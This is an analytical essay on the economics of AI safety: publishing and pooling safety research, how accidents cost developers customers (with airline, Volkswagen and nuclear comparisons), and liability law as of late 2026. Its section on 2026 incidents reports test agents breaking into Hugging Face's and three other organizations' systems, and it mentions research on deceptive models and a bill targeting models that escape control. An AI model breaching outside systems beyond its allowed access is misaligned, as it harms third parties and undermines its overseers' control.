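Anthropic gave away several results on automated safety research in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that fixes safety failures in language models, such as telling users what they want to hear. The work came from an Anthropic fellowship program, and anyone can download the code.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) addresses a version of the scalable oversight problem, in which a strong model must be trained with only a weaker one to supervise it. Nine AI agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve by learning from correct answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents had far more time, 800 hours in total,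 but the computing cost only about $18,000.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure without making the models less capable. For deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The fixes also worked on models more than four times as large as the ones Claude developed them on, which suggests that other developers could use them too. These scores show only that the fixes work on failures researchers already know how to measure.

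If agents can repeat this kind of work for a few thousand dollars, secrecy is worth less, since a rival with a good enough model could soon find the method on its own. A developer might also publish to attract researchers or improve its reputation. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes commitments in which Amazon says it funds academic research on alignment and publishes its own findings at conferences. The main reason to keep safety methods secret is that they can improve a rival's product.

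A developer also gains from publishing if the method prevents industry-wide losses that rivals' accidents would have caused. Suppose that accidents happen in proportion to use and that the inventor has a share *s* of both use and revenue. Let *K* be the industry-wide loss that the method would prevent if every developer used it. Rivals would cause a fraction 1 − *s* of that loss, and the inventor would bear a fraction *s* of whatever they caused, so:

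gain from publishing = s × (1 − s) × K

If *K* is $100 million, a developer with half the market gains $25 million by publishing. A developer with 10 percent gains only $9 million because it bears little of the loss, and so does one with 90 percent, because its rivals are too small to cause much of it. If publishing would cost each of them $15 million in sales, only the one with half the market would publish. (The lost sales would really depend on market share too, so the peak needn't be at exactly half.)

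Secrecy does less damage when the developer that invents a safety method is dominant. If a developer with 90 percent of the market keeps the method to itself, 90 percent of use still becomes safer, compared with 10 percent if a developer with a 10 percent share does the same. This is probably the best argument for dominance with respect to research results. It applies well to ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice, which become rarer as more people use the safer model, but poorly to misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model, and to a catastrophe that a single careless developer could cause.

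Publishing safety research can also harm society, because details of a safeguard can help attackers get around it and some research could help foreign governments. A developer can instead let a few outsiders check its work in confidence. OpenAI began doing this in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under rules that cover what they can publish and when (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This helps outsiders judge whether a safeguard works without giving the safeguard to rivals.

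### Sharing the cost

Developers can also pay for safety research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that this would help prevent a race in which companies cut back on safety to gain market share.

In the earlier example of a month's testing, a developer with 90 percent of the market captured $82 million of the $100 million benefit. If all the developers decided jointly, they would count $85 million, since together they would bear the whole industry-wide loss. Cooperation could therefore give developers slightly more incentive to test than near-monopoly does, without anyone dominating the market. The remaining $15 million is harm to outsiders that the developers don't expect to pay for, and they would ignore it in either case.

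Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, in 2023. They and philanthropists also set up a fund for independent researchers. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists Schmidt Sciences and the programmer Jaan Tallinn among the philanthropic backers. The Meridian Institute, a separate organization, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The second of the two grant rounds so far drew more than 100 proposals, as the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports.

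The fund has a little over $10 million. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which is about $10 million every five hours. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, and a company that gives nothing can still read the results, so the fund's size is what one would expect if each company hoped that the others would pay.

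Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one of the fund's projects, the Virology Capabilities Test, as a way to find out whether AI models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. The Forum also has a program for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, and in late 2026 it asked for public comments on a framework for jailbreaks. All three mainly concern misuse, which companies can cooperate on fairly easily because a rival that learns about a new jailbreak doesn't get a better product to sell. It would be harder to get them to share something like RLHF before it had made anyone money.

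### Research that prevents a catastrophe

Nelson's analysis fits interpretability research quite well, because the findings are unpredictable and others can use them. It is a much weaker fit for research whose main benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

Du Pont had no reason to want competitors to copy its research, but a developer that knows how to prevent a catastrophe should want rivals to use the method, since a catastrophe at a rival could ruin the developer too. The developer may be willing to give the method away and still hope that a rival pays for the research. Selling many products doesn't solve this problem, because although it gives a company more chances to profit from an unexpected material like nylon, preventing a catastrophe isn't worth ten times as much to a company with ten products.

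It is also very hard to tell whether safety research has succeeded. Du Pont could count its sales of nylon, but if no catastrophe happens, an AI developer can't easily tell whether its research prevented one or none was coming. Anthropic's draft prospectus described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, according to The Indian Express. Managers will find it hard to defend a safety budget with unclear returns when other teams want the same computers, and a larger market share doesn't improve the evidence that the research works.

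Waiting for a finding to become commercially useful is also riskier in safety research than in other research. In Gan's model of rapid AI progress, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so a developer should do relatively more of its safety research early, while its AI systems are still weak. The model's numbers come from a hypothetical scenario, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Commercial incentives tend to delay this research, because a developer gains little from controlling a dangerous system until it has built one.

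## Which firms lose customers after an accident

An accident can reduce a company's sales in two ways. Some customers switch to a rival. Others stop buying from anyone, which lowers the industry's total sales.

Microsoft warned investors in its 2018 annual report that controversial data practices "by Microsoft or others" could make people less willing to accept AI, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). A dominant company bears more of any resulting industry-wide loss, but it may lose fewer customers to competitors.

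### How market share changes the penalty

Suppose developers sell $100 billion worth of AI a year between them. One of them has an accident, and 20 percent of its customers want to leave for a rival. Buyers also lose some trust in AI generally, which costs every developer 5 percent of its sales. Not everyone who wants to leave will find a suitable alternative, so suppose the chance of finding one equals the rivals' combined market share. For a developer with a share *s*, the losses in billions of dollars are then:

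loss from switching = 20 × s × (1 − s)

its part of the industry-wide loss = 5 × s

| Developer's market share | Loss from switching | Part of industry-wide loss | Total | Total as a percentage of its own sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.3 billion | 23% |
| 50% | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 15% |
| 90% | $1.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 7% |

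The developer with 90 percent of the market loses less than the one with half, even though it sells nearly twice as much. It bears more of the industry-wide loss, but hardly any of its unhappy customers can switch to a competitor. But if only 5 percent of customers wanted to switch and the whole industry lost 20 percent of its sales, the developer with 90 percent would lose about $18 billion and the one with half would lose about $11 billion. So dominance increases the loss from an accident only if the industry-wide loss is large enough compared with the loss from switching.

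Market share is also only a rough guide to whether customers have alternatives. A developer with 90 percent of sales could lose them quickly if a rival offers a nearly identical model at the same price, while one with 30 percent could keep almost all its customers if they have built their software around its model and would have to retest it on another.

Society loses little when customers switch to a rival after an accident, but a developer's fear of losing them is still useful because it can partly make up for harm to outsiders that the developer doesn't pay for. Theoretical findings are mixed on whether competition makes companies take more care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews models in which companies with very similar products compete so hard on safety that they take too much care, while companies whose products are hard to replace take too little. But it also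 reviews models in which a good reputation does less to keep products safe as the number of companies grows.

Market share also affects whether a developer benefits from a rival's accident. Suppose there are only two developers, with the same numbers as in the table. If they split the market evenly, an accident at one brings the other $5 billion in new sales and costs it $2.5 billion in lost trust, a net gain of $2.5 billion. If the accident happens at a rival with 10 percent of the market, the dominant developer gains $1.8 billion and loses $4.5 billion, a net loss of $2.7 billion. In this example, a developer wants its rival to avoid accidents only if its own share is above 75 percent. This is a better argument for dominance than a developer's fear of its own accidents.

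### Airlines that crash

Airline crashes provide some of the best evidence on how customers react, because they are public and have happened often enough to study statistically. Airlines are insured for most of the direct costs of a crash, but they can't insure against passengers staying away. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how much traffic American airlines would have had without a fatal accident and compared this with their actual traffic.

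*Fear of Flying?*, a review by Rose (1991), reports that airlines lost virtually no demand after accidents between 1960 and 1977, when the government still controlled fares and routes. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost an average total of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months but mostly in the first two. This estimate is at best marginally statistically significant. Passengers may have reacted more strongly in the later period because deregulation gave them more choice of airline, but 13 accidents are too few to test that explanation.

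In Taiwan, an airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average after an accident, according to a study of data from 1981 to 1999 (Wong and Yeh 2003, reported in Savage, *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*). The total loss was about 55 percent of one month's traffic, roughly four times the American estimate. Rival airlines also temporarily lost about 5 percent of their traffic, so some people evidently stopped flying rather than switching airlines.

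Borenstein and Zimmerman also looked at share prices, which reflect the profits that investors expect. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's value fell by about 1.3 percent on the first day of trading. Rose puts the average loss at $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman called the fall quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society.

The fall in share prices also seems too small for the estimated loss of traffic. According to Rose, the 13 later accidents cost airlines an average of more than $100 million each in revenue. An airline saves very little by flying with a few more seats empty, so its profits should have fallen by nearly as much. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, describe a similar gap for an average-sized airline, between a $4.5 million fall in share value and about $40 million in lost demand. Either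 investors underestimated the losses or the estimates of lost traffic are too high.

Some of the loss in share value doesn't come from losing customers. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) studied 34 crashes caused by pilot error and found that the airline's value fell by about 2.3 percent over two days. Rose estimates that higher insurance premiums account for a third to a half of that. The fall was about half as large after 22 crashes that weren't the airline's fault, but that estimate is so imprecise that the two groups may not really differ.

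Passengers may care about safety even if they react weakly to a crash. They know that even a careful airline may crash occasionally, so one crash might not change their opinion of it. They could still abandon an airline that turned out to be much more careless than they had thought. As Rose points out, these studies can't distinguish a market that would punish carelessness so severely that no airline risks it from one that barely punishes it.

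### Airlines that compete with them

After a crash, a rival airline gains some passengers who switch and loses others who stop flying. If these effects are about the same size, the rival's total traffic won't show either one. Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated a very small fall in rivals' traffic overall, but the estimate was imprecise. After the eight deadliest crashes, rivals' traffic may have risen by about 1 percent for a month.

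Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two effects by measuring how much each rival's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. An airline that flies the same routes can pick up passengers who switch, while an airline with no routes in common can't. They estimated an equation of this form:

change in a rival's share price = a + b × overlap

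The change is adjusted for the stock market's overall movement. The number *a* is the effect on an airline with no overlap, so a negative value indicates an industry-wide loss. A positive *b* indicates switching, because airlines with more overlap did better. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both in data from 1978 to 1996. The leading AI developers sell similar models to many of the same customers, so their overlap is high. An accident at one could therefore bring the others a lot of new business even while it damages trust in all of them.

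Whether rivals gain or lose may depend on how bad the accident is. In *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found that rivals' share prices rose after crashes with few deaths but fell after large disasters. If the same is true of AI, a developer with a large market share has most reason to worry about the worst accidents, including those at other companies. The American traffic figures don't show this pattern, since rivals seem to have gained traffic after the deadliest crashes, but the gain was tiny and their share prices didn't rise.

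Sometimes an accident hurts every firm that uses the same machine. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, soon grounded all DC-10s. Rose reports that American's shares fell by 5.3 percent on the news and those of other airlines with DC-10s fell by 2.9 percent, while airlines without them were unaffected. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had lost about 10 percent of its value in the four days after the crash and lost another 10 percent when the regulator grounded the planes.

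Passengers seem to have had little to do with these losses. A study of 18 routes found no systematic change in their behavior in the six months after the crash. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, about one in three passengers booking in the first two weeks avoided the plane, but bookings mostly recovered within eight weeks. Investors in 1979 may have been reacting mainly to the regulator.

A similar pattern could occur in AI, because many companies build products on one developer's model. If a regulator ordered the developer to withdraw the model, those companies would lose sales without having had an accident themselves. A dominant developer would put more companies in this position.

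### Volkswagen and Boeing

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, compared how different carmakers' sales changed after the scandal and used a model of how buyers choose between cars to explain the changes. They estimated that American buyers valued cars from German companies other than Volkswagen at $2,057 less on average, which reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6 percent.

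Some people who gave up on Volkswagen bought another German car instead. Even after allowing for this, other German carmakers' sales were down by 23.5 percent, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The loss from distrust was about three times as large as the gain from switching. This is much stronger evidence of an industry-wide loss than the airline studies provide, but it comes from a single scandal that involved deliberate deception, which may damage trust in similar companies more than an accident does.

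The Volkswagen study also shows that buyers may not blame a whole industry equally, since they seem to have grouped carmakers by nationality. Nobody knows how customers would group AI developers. If an accident made them distrust all AI, a developer's part of the loss would depend on its share of all AI revenue. If they distrusted only autonomous agents, or only American companies, its share of revenue in that smaller group would matter more. They might also have good reason to distrust companies that use similar methods, since an accident at one is evidence that the others could have the same fault.

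Market share after an accident can be a misleading measure of how many customers switched. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* compares deliveries of the 737 with those of its main competitor, the Airbus A320 family. Boeing's share of these deliveries fell from 48 percent in 2018 to 9 percent in 2020 and had recovered to only 31 percent in 2024.

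Airbus's market share rose because Boeing delivered fewer planes. Airbus's own A320-family deliveries fell from 626 in 2018 to 602 in 2024, calculated by subtracting Boeing's planes from the totals. Customers can switch only if a rival has the capacity to serve them, and AI developers are often short of computing power. Even a developer with a modest market share could therefore keep many dissatisfied customers.

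### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

Mainstream airlines from the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and they rarely mention safety in their advertising. In theory, Savage explains, they should instead offer different levels of safety at different prices, because competitors whose products differ don't have to cut prices as much.

The main reason is that passengers can't tell how safe an airline is. Crashes are rare and often have bizarre causes, so the latest one is little guide to the risk of the next. Passengers usually can't find out how well an airline trains its pilots or maintains its planes, and even experts don't know exactly how training and maintenance affect the chance of a crash. An airline that spent more on safety would have to charge more, and passengers wouldn't know what they were paying for. They can easily compare schedules and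 legroom, so airlines compete on those instead.

Talking about crashes may also frighten people away from flying altogether, so an airline will at most hint at safety, for instance by mentioning how experienced its mechanics are.

If passengers don't notice extra safety, they may not notice when an airline cuts it either. The airline saves money immediately, while its accident rate may not visibly rise for several years. Savage thinks passengers do recognize a few "notorious" airlines, but it is still unclear how an airline gets such a reputation or how many crashes it takes. Regulation probably does a lot to keep the others from reducing safety.

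Similarly, AI customers can see how often a model makes ordinary mistakes in their own work, but not how likely it is to cause a disaster. The threat of losing customers should therefore push developers to fix common failures more than rare ones. Unlike airlines, some AI developers advertise their concern for safety. This could make an accident more damaging for them, because companies with a good reputation lose more from each incident, according to Rhee and Haunschild (2006), cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

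Customers can compare safety more easily if somebody else tests it. American car insurers fund a research institute that publishes ratings of how well cars protect people in crashes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that three large insurers with 80 percent of the market can organize this much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. Concentration among the companies that pay for accidents helps here, but the carmakers still have to compete.

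### How nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to worry about each other's accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, they feared that another serious accident anywhere could lead the government to close every plant. Dozens of companies ran or were building reactors, so each would bear only a small part of the industry's loss. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect all their plants.

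Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO works. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, some on loan from other operators, to examine each plant every couple of years. It grades the plant and reports to the company's chief executive. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run company has to face the people whose businesses he is endangering. INPO doesn't publish its findings, which makes it easier for plant staff to be frank with the inspectors. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums.

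Pressure from other operators wasn't always enough. INPO repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top two executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on having a government regulator behind it, because operators who ignored INPO's inspectors risked punishment by the regulator.

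Plants became much more reliable over the decade. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

INPO is important evidence against the idea that only a dominant company will protect an industry's reputation, because nuclear operators did so together although none of them had a large share of the industry. But most of them were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so an operator lost nothing by helping another run its plant better. AI developers do compete, so they would be much more reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine their systems. Independent inspectors could reduce this problem, but they would still need some way to make a developer act on what they found.

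### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

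The organizations that the agents broke into were harmed as outsiders. Even if some were also customers, canceling their subscriptions would be a very small punishment for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The courts would have to decide whether these organizations can recover their costs.

Neither developer's sales collapsed. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to about $10 billion in the third quarter, which began just before the attack. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion. Both may still have lost customers, because sales might have grown even faster without the incidents. If OpenAI had lost 10 to 15 percent of one month's revenue, similar to the American airlines' loss of traffic, that would have been about $330 million to $500 million, too little to detect in a quarterly total growing so fast. A loss on the Taiwanese scale would have been about $1.8 billion, which would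 be easier to notice, but growth could still hide it.

Anthropic's revenue lead doesn't show that customers left OpenAI for it. Its annualized revenue had already passed $65 billion by the end of July, about two weeks after the attack, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

Political scrutiny fell partly on OpenAI alone and partly on the industry. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed what had happened, so it may not have been a response to the incidents.

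The rules that followed were mild. In late September, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies may have signed partly because of the incidents, but they had other reasons too, including public concern about how quickly AI was advancing. OpenAI also had a setback of its own when it paused some of its training.

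OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents within weeks of each other, so a customer looking for a safer supplier had little reason to switch between them. This weakens the commercial penalty for an incident much as dominance does, even though neither company has a monopoly. A serious accident at only one of them would better test whether customers leave.

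## How much harm a developer can be made to pay for

If an AI agent breaks into the computer systems of a company that has no dealings with the agent's developer, the company can't take its business elsewhere, but it can sue. Liability turns harm to outsiders into a cost for the developer. The size of that cost depends on the liability share *l*, the fraction of the harm the developer expects to pay for.

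A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability is useful because people disagree so much about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to decide beforehand which precautions are worth their cost, whereas under liability a developer that thinks its model is safe can release it and pays if it is wrong.

### How harm drops out of the bill

Suppose an agent does $100 million of damage to outsiders, who trace $80 million of it to the agent and never find out where the rest came from. They can prove in court that a fault in the model caused $50 million of the damage. A customer was running the agent at the time, and the court holds the customer responsible for $20 million of that. The developer pays the remaining $30 million, so *l* is 0.3.

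In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish companies that never get caught from companies that can't pay, which lawyers and economists used to treat as the same problem. If half of all accidents go untraced, a developer expects to pay half the cost of every accident, whether large or small. If it can't pay more than $10 billion, it takes into account the full cost of accidents that cost less than that, and ignores only the part of a larger one above $10 billion. A court could correct for untraced accidents by doubling the damages in the cases that reach it, but this has no effect if the developer already can't pay the original damages.

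Courts have occasionally used market share to decide who pays for harm that can't be traced to a particular company. Women in California sued drug companies over cancers they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken while pregnant decades earlier. Most couldn't find out which company had made the pills. In 1980 the state's supreme court let them collect from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Under that rule, a developer with 90 percent of the market would pay for 90 percent of untraceable harm, so dominance would raise *l* directly. But courts have rarely applied the rule to other products, and AI models are not interchangeable the way the pills were.

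Causation is hard to prove with chatbots because a person's own decisions come between the answer and the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product, and pointed to its terms of use, which forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. Victims face a similar difficulty when a criminal uses a model to attack them. The criminal is the obvious person to blame but usually can't pay, so the victim has to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack and prevented it.

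A developer's contracts can limit what it owes its customers, but not what it owes a stranger whose network an agent attacks, because the stranger never agreed to them. A business that gets sued over something its AI system did may also have a contract in which the developer promises to reimburse it. Anthropic has made some promises of this kind with no upper limit, according to Insurance Business' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Developers presumably offer them because customers could otherwise go to a rival. A dominant developer could refuse more easily, so a larger market share may lower *l*.

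### When the damages exceed what the developer owns

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution lowers expected harm by $500 million, so it is worth taking. The developer's decision depends on how much it owns and on the legal rule. *Strict liability* makes it pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was, while a *negligence* rule makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. In this example, the court considers the precaution part of reasonable care.

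| Developer's assets | Expected payments avoided, strict liability | Expected payments avoided, negligence | Takes the $300 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Under neither rule |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Under negligence only |
| $80 billion | $400 million | $800 million | Under both rules |

Negligence gives a stronger incentive here because taking the precaution removes the developer's liability completely, while under strict liability the precaution only halves the chance of having to pay. The developer needs $60 billion in assets to have enough reason to take the precaution under strict liability, but only $30 billion under negligence.

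However, the negligence rule works only if the court can tell what reasonable care would have been. Judges know roughly how a careful driver behaves, but not which tests a careful developer should run on a new kind of model. The rule also gives a developer no reason to hold back a model that is dangerous even with reasonable precautions, because a developer that took those precautions owes nothing.

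Shavell distinguishes between taking too little care in a risky activity and engaging in the activity at all. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it can lose. The equivalent choice for an AI developer is whether to train or release a dangerous model.

Insurance doesn't automatically solve this. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. The companies that most need liability insurance therefore have the least reason to buy it. If the law requires them to buy it, the result depends on whether the insurer can check a company's precautions. If it can, it will charge less for good ones, which encourages the company to take them. If it can't, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than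 one that could lose its own assets. Shavell gives the example of a utility whose insurer can't tell how well it trains its plant operators. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it worried about this effect.

A government could also require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before it may do dangerous work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep out companies that should be allowed to operate. A small developer might be willing to pay the full *expected* cost of the harm it could cause, say $100 million, but not have the $10 billion needed to cover the worst accident. In AI, such a rule would favor the richest companies.

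### What a dominant developer has to lose

The judgment-proof problem is a reason to prefer large developers even if there are no industry-wide losses. A company with a large share of revenue can usually accumulate more assets, so courts can make it pay for more of the harm it causes. In the table, only the richest developer takes the precaution under both rules.

How much a developer can be made to pay depends on its wealth, and market share is only a rough guide to that. Google's parent company makes large profits from advertising, so it could pay far more than its share of the AI market suggests. A developer with most of the AI market but thin profits could be closer to judgment-proof than a diversified rival with a tenth of the market.

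Anthropic could cover a very large accident with its own money. It had about $131 billion on hand before its public share sale on November 19, which raised another $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). But it has also promised to spend several times that amount, mostly on computing. Suppose a developer goes bankrupt with $130 billion left, owing $200 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers. If the law gives neither group priority, each gets 26 cents on the dollar, and the victims receive $52 billion.

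Shareholders have more to lose than the company's cash, since investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in the offering. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that a private funding round had valued it at $965 billion at the end of May, nearly six months earlier. But this value depends on expected profits, so it can fall quickly. If a catastrophe drove away customers and led governments to restrict AI, a $1.5 trillion company might be worth $300 billion before any court ruled on damages. Its shareholders could then lose at most another $300 billion, even if victims were owed $1 trillion.

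The captured fraction needs correcting because its numerator adds up the developer's own losses, its part of the industry-wide loss and its liability as if the company could always bear all three. The total can't exceed what the company is worth. A dominant developer that loses most of its value through lost business has little left to lose through liability.

Large companies can also protect their assets from damage claims, for example by putting dangerous work in a separate company that owns very little. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated in 1990 that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. A court can sometimes make the parent company pay, but usually only if the parent abused the arrangement. AI developers may find it hard to separate their risks this way, because the model that could cause a catastrophe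 is often the one that earns most of the revenue. A robotics business or a biology laboratory would be easier to separate.

A developer can also ask lawmakers to limit its liability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work Part II* lists rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media among the activities that have received liability waivers in the United States. A limit on liability protects every developer, so each would prefer that another pay for the lobbying. If a limit would save the industry $1 billion and the campaign for it would cost $200 million, a developer facing 40 percent of the claims would gain by paying for the whole campaign, while one facing 10 percent would not. A dominant developer would therefore invest in the industry's legal protection for the same reason that it would invest in the industry's safety.

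A dominant developer may also expect a rescue. If hospitals and banks run on its models, a government may not want to let it close. Similarly, the California utility PG&E kept supplying electricity through its bankruptcy after its equipment had started deadly wildfires. A rescue that doesn't protect shareholders still leaves them with reason to fear an accident. But some people in the AI industry have already asked the US government to cover part of their liability, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This coverage would protect shareholders too, unless developers paid a fair price for it.

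### The law in late 2026

Victims seeking to make American AI developers pay for harm mostly rely on the general law of negligence and defective products, since no special body of law covers these claims. Courts have only begun to work out how the general law applies.

The suits so far concern smaller harms than the ones safety researchers worry about most. Families have alleged that chatbots encouraged suicides and murders. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several such suits, without disclosing the terms. The largest known payment, which did not involve physical harm, is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Insurance Business reports that insurance did not cover all of it. The sum is about a thousandth of Anthropic's value at its share offering, so a growing developer can survive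 a very large settlement.

AI companies probably have less legal protection than earlier internet companies did. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, shields websites from liability for what their users post. It may not protect a chatbot's developer, because the developer's own system writes the answers. Hindustan Times cites insurers who think the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers specialize in AI, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. A potential claim is also worth much less than a court judgment.

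State laws on the most advanced AI mainly require reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue. The published plans could still help them, because a victim can argue that a developer was careless if it broke its own plan.

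The European Union has both kinds of rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents. Regulators can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, but the fines don't go to victims. Compensation comes under a separate directive on defective products, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. If the technology makes a case too difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. This addresses one of the main reasons developers don't pay for harm. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an agent broke into would need to use other law.

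Several US senators from both parties want to go further and hold both makers and users civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses an advanced model, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

A separate group of Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" in September. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The same package would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Whether the package increased *l* would depend on whether victims could use the duty in court and on which state laws it displaced. Reuters thought it was unlikely to become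 law because President Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

The FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives would also override some state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would keep "generally applicable law." Ordinary negligence suits would presumably still be allowed. In November one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the bill does.

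Developers have taken different positions on liability. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislature to refocus SB 1047, a safety bill, on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they actually caused. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected a developer from liability for mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic was earning a lot of money by then and could have used the protection itself, so its opposition is some evidence that a large developer won't always lobby for its narrow financial interest.

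Anthropic's proposals for federal law deal largely with preventing harm. The five principles that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026 include mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that a draft bill from the company would let a court halt a model that posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Stopping a model in time is better than compensating people afterward, but such a high threshold would leave most harm for the ordinary courts to deal with.

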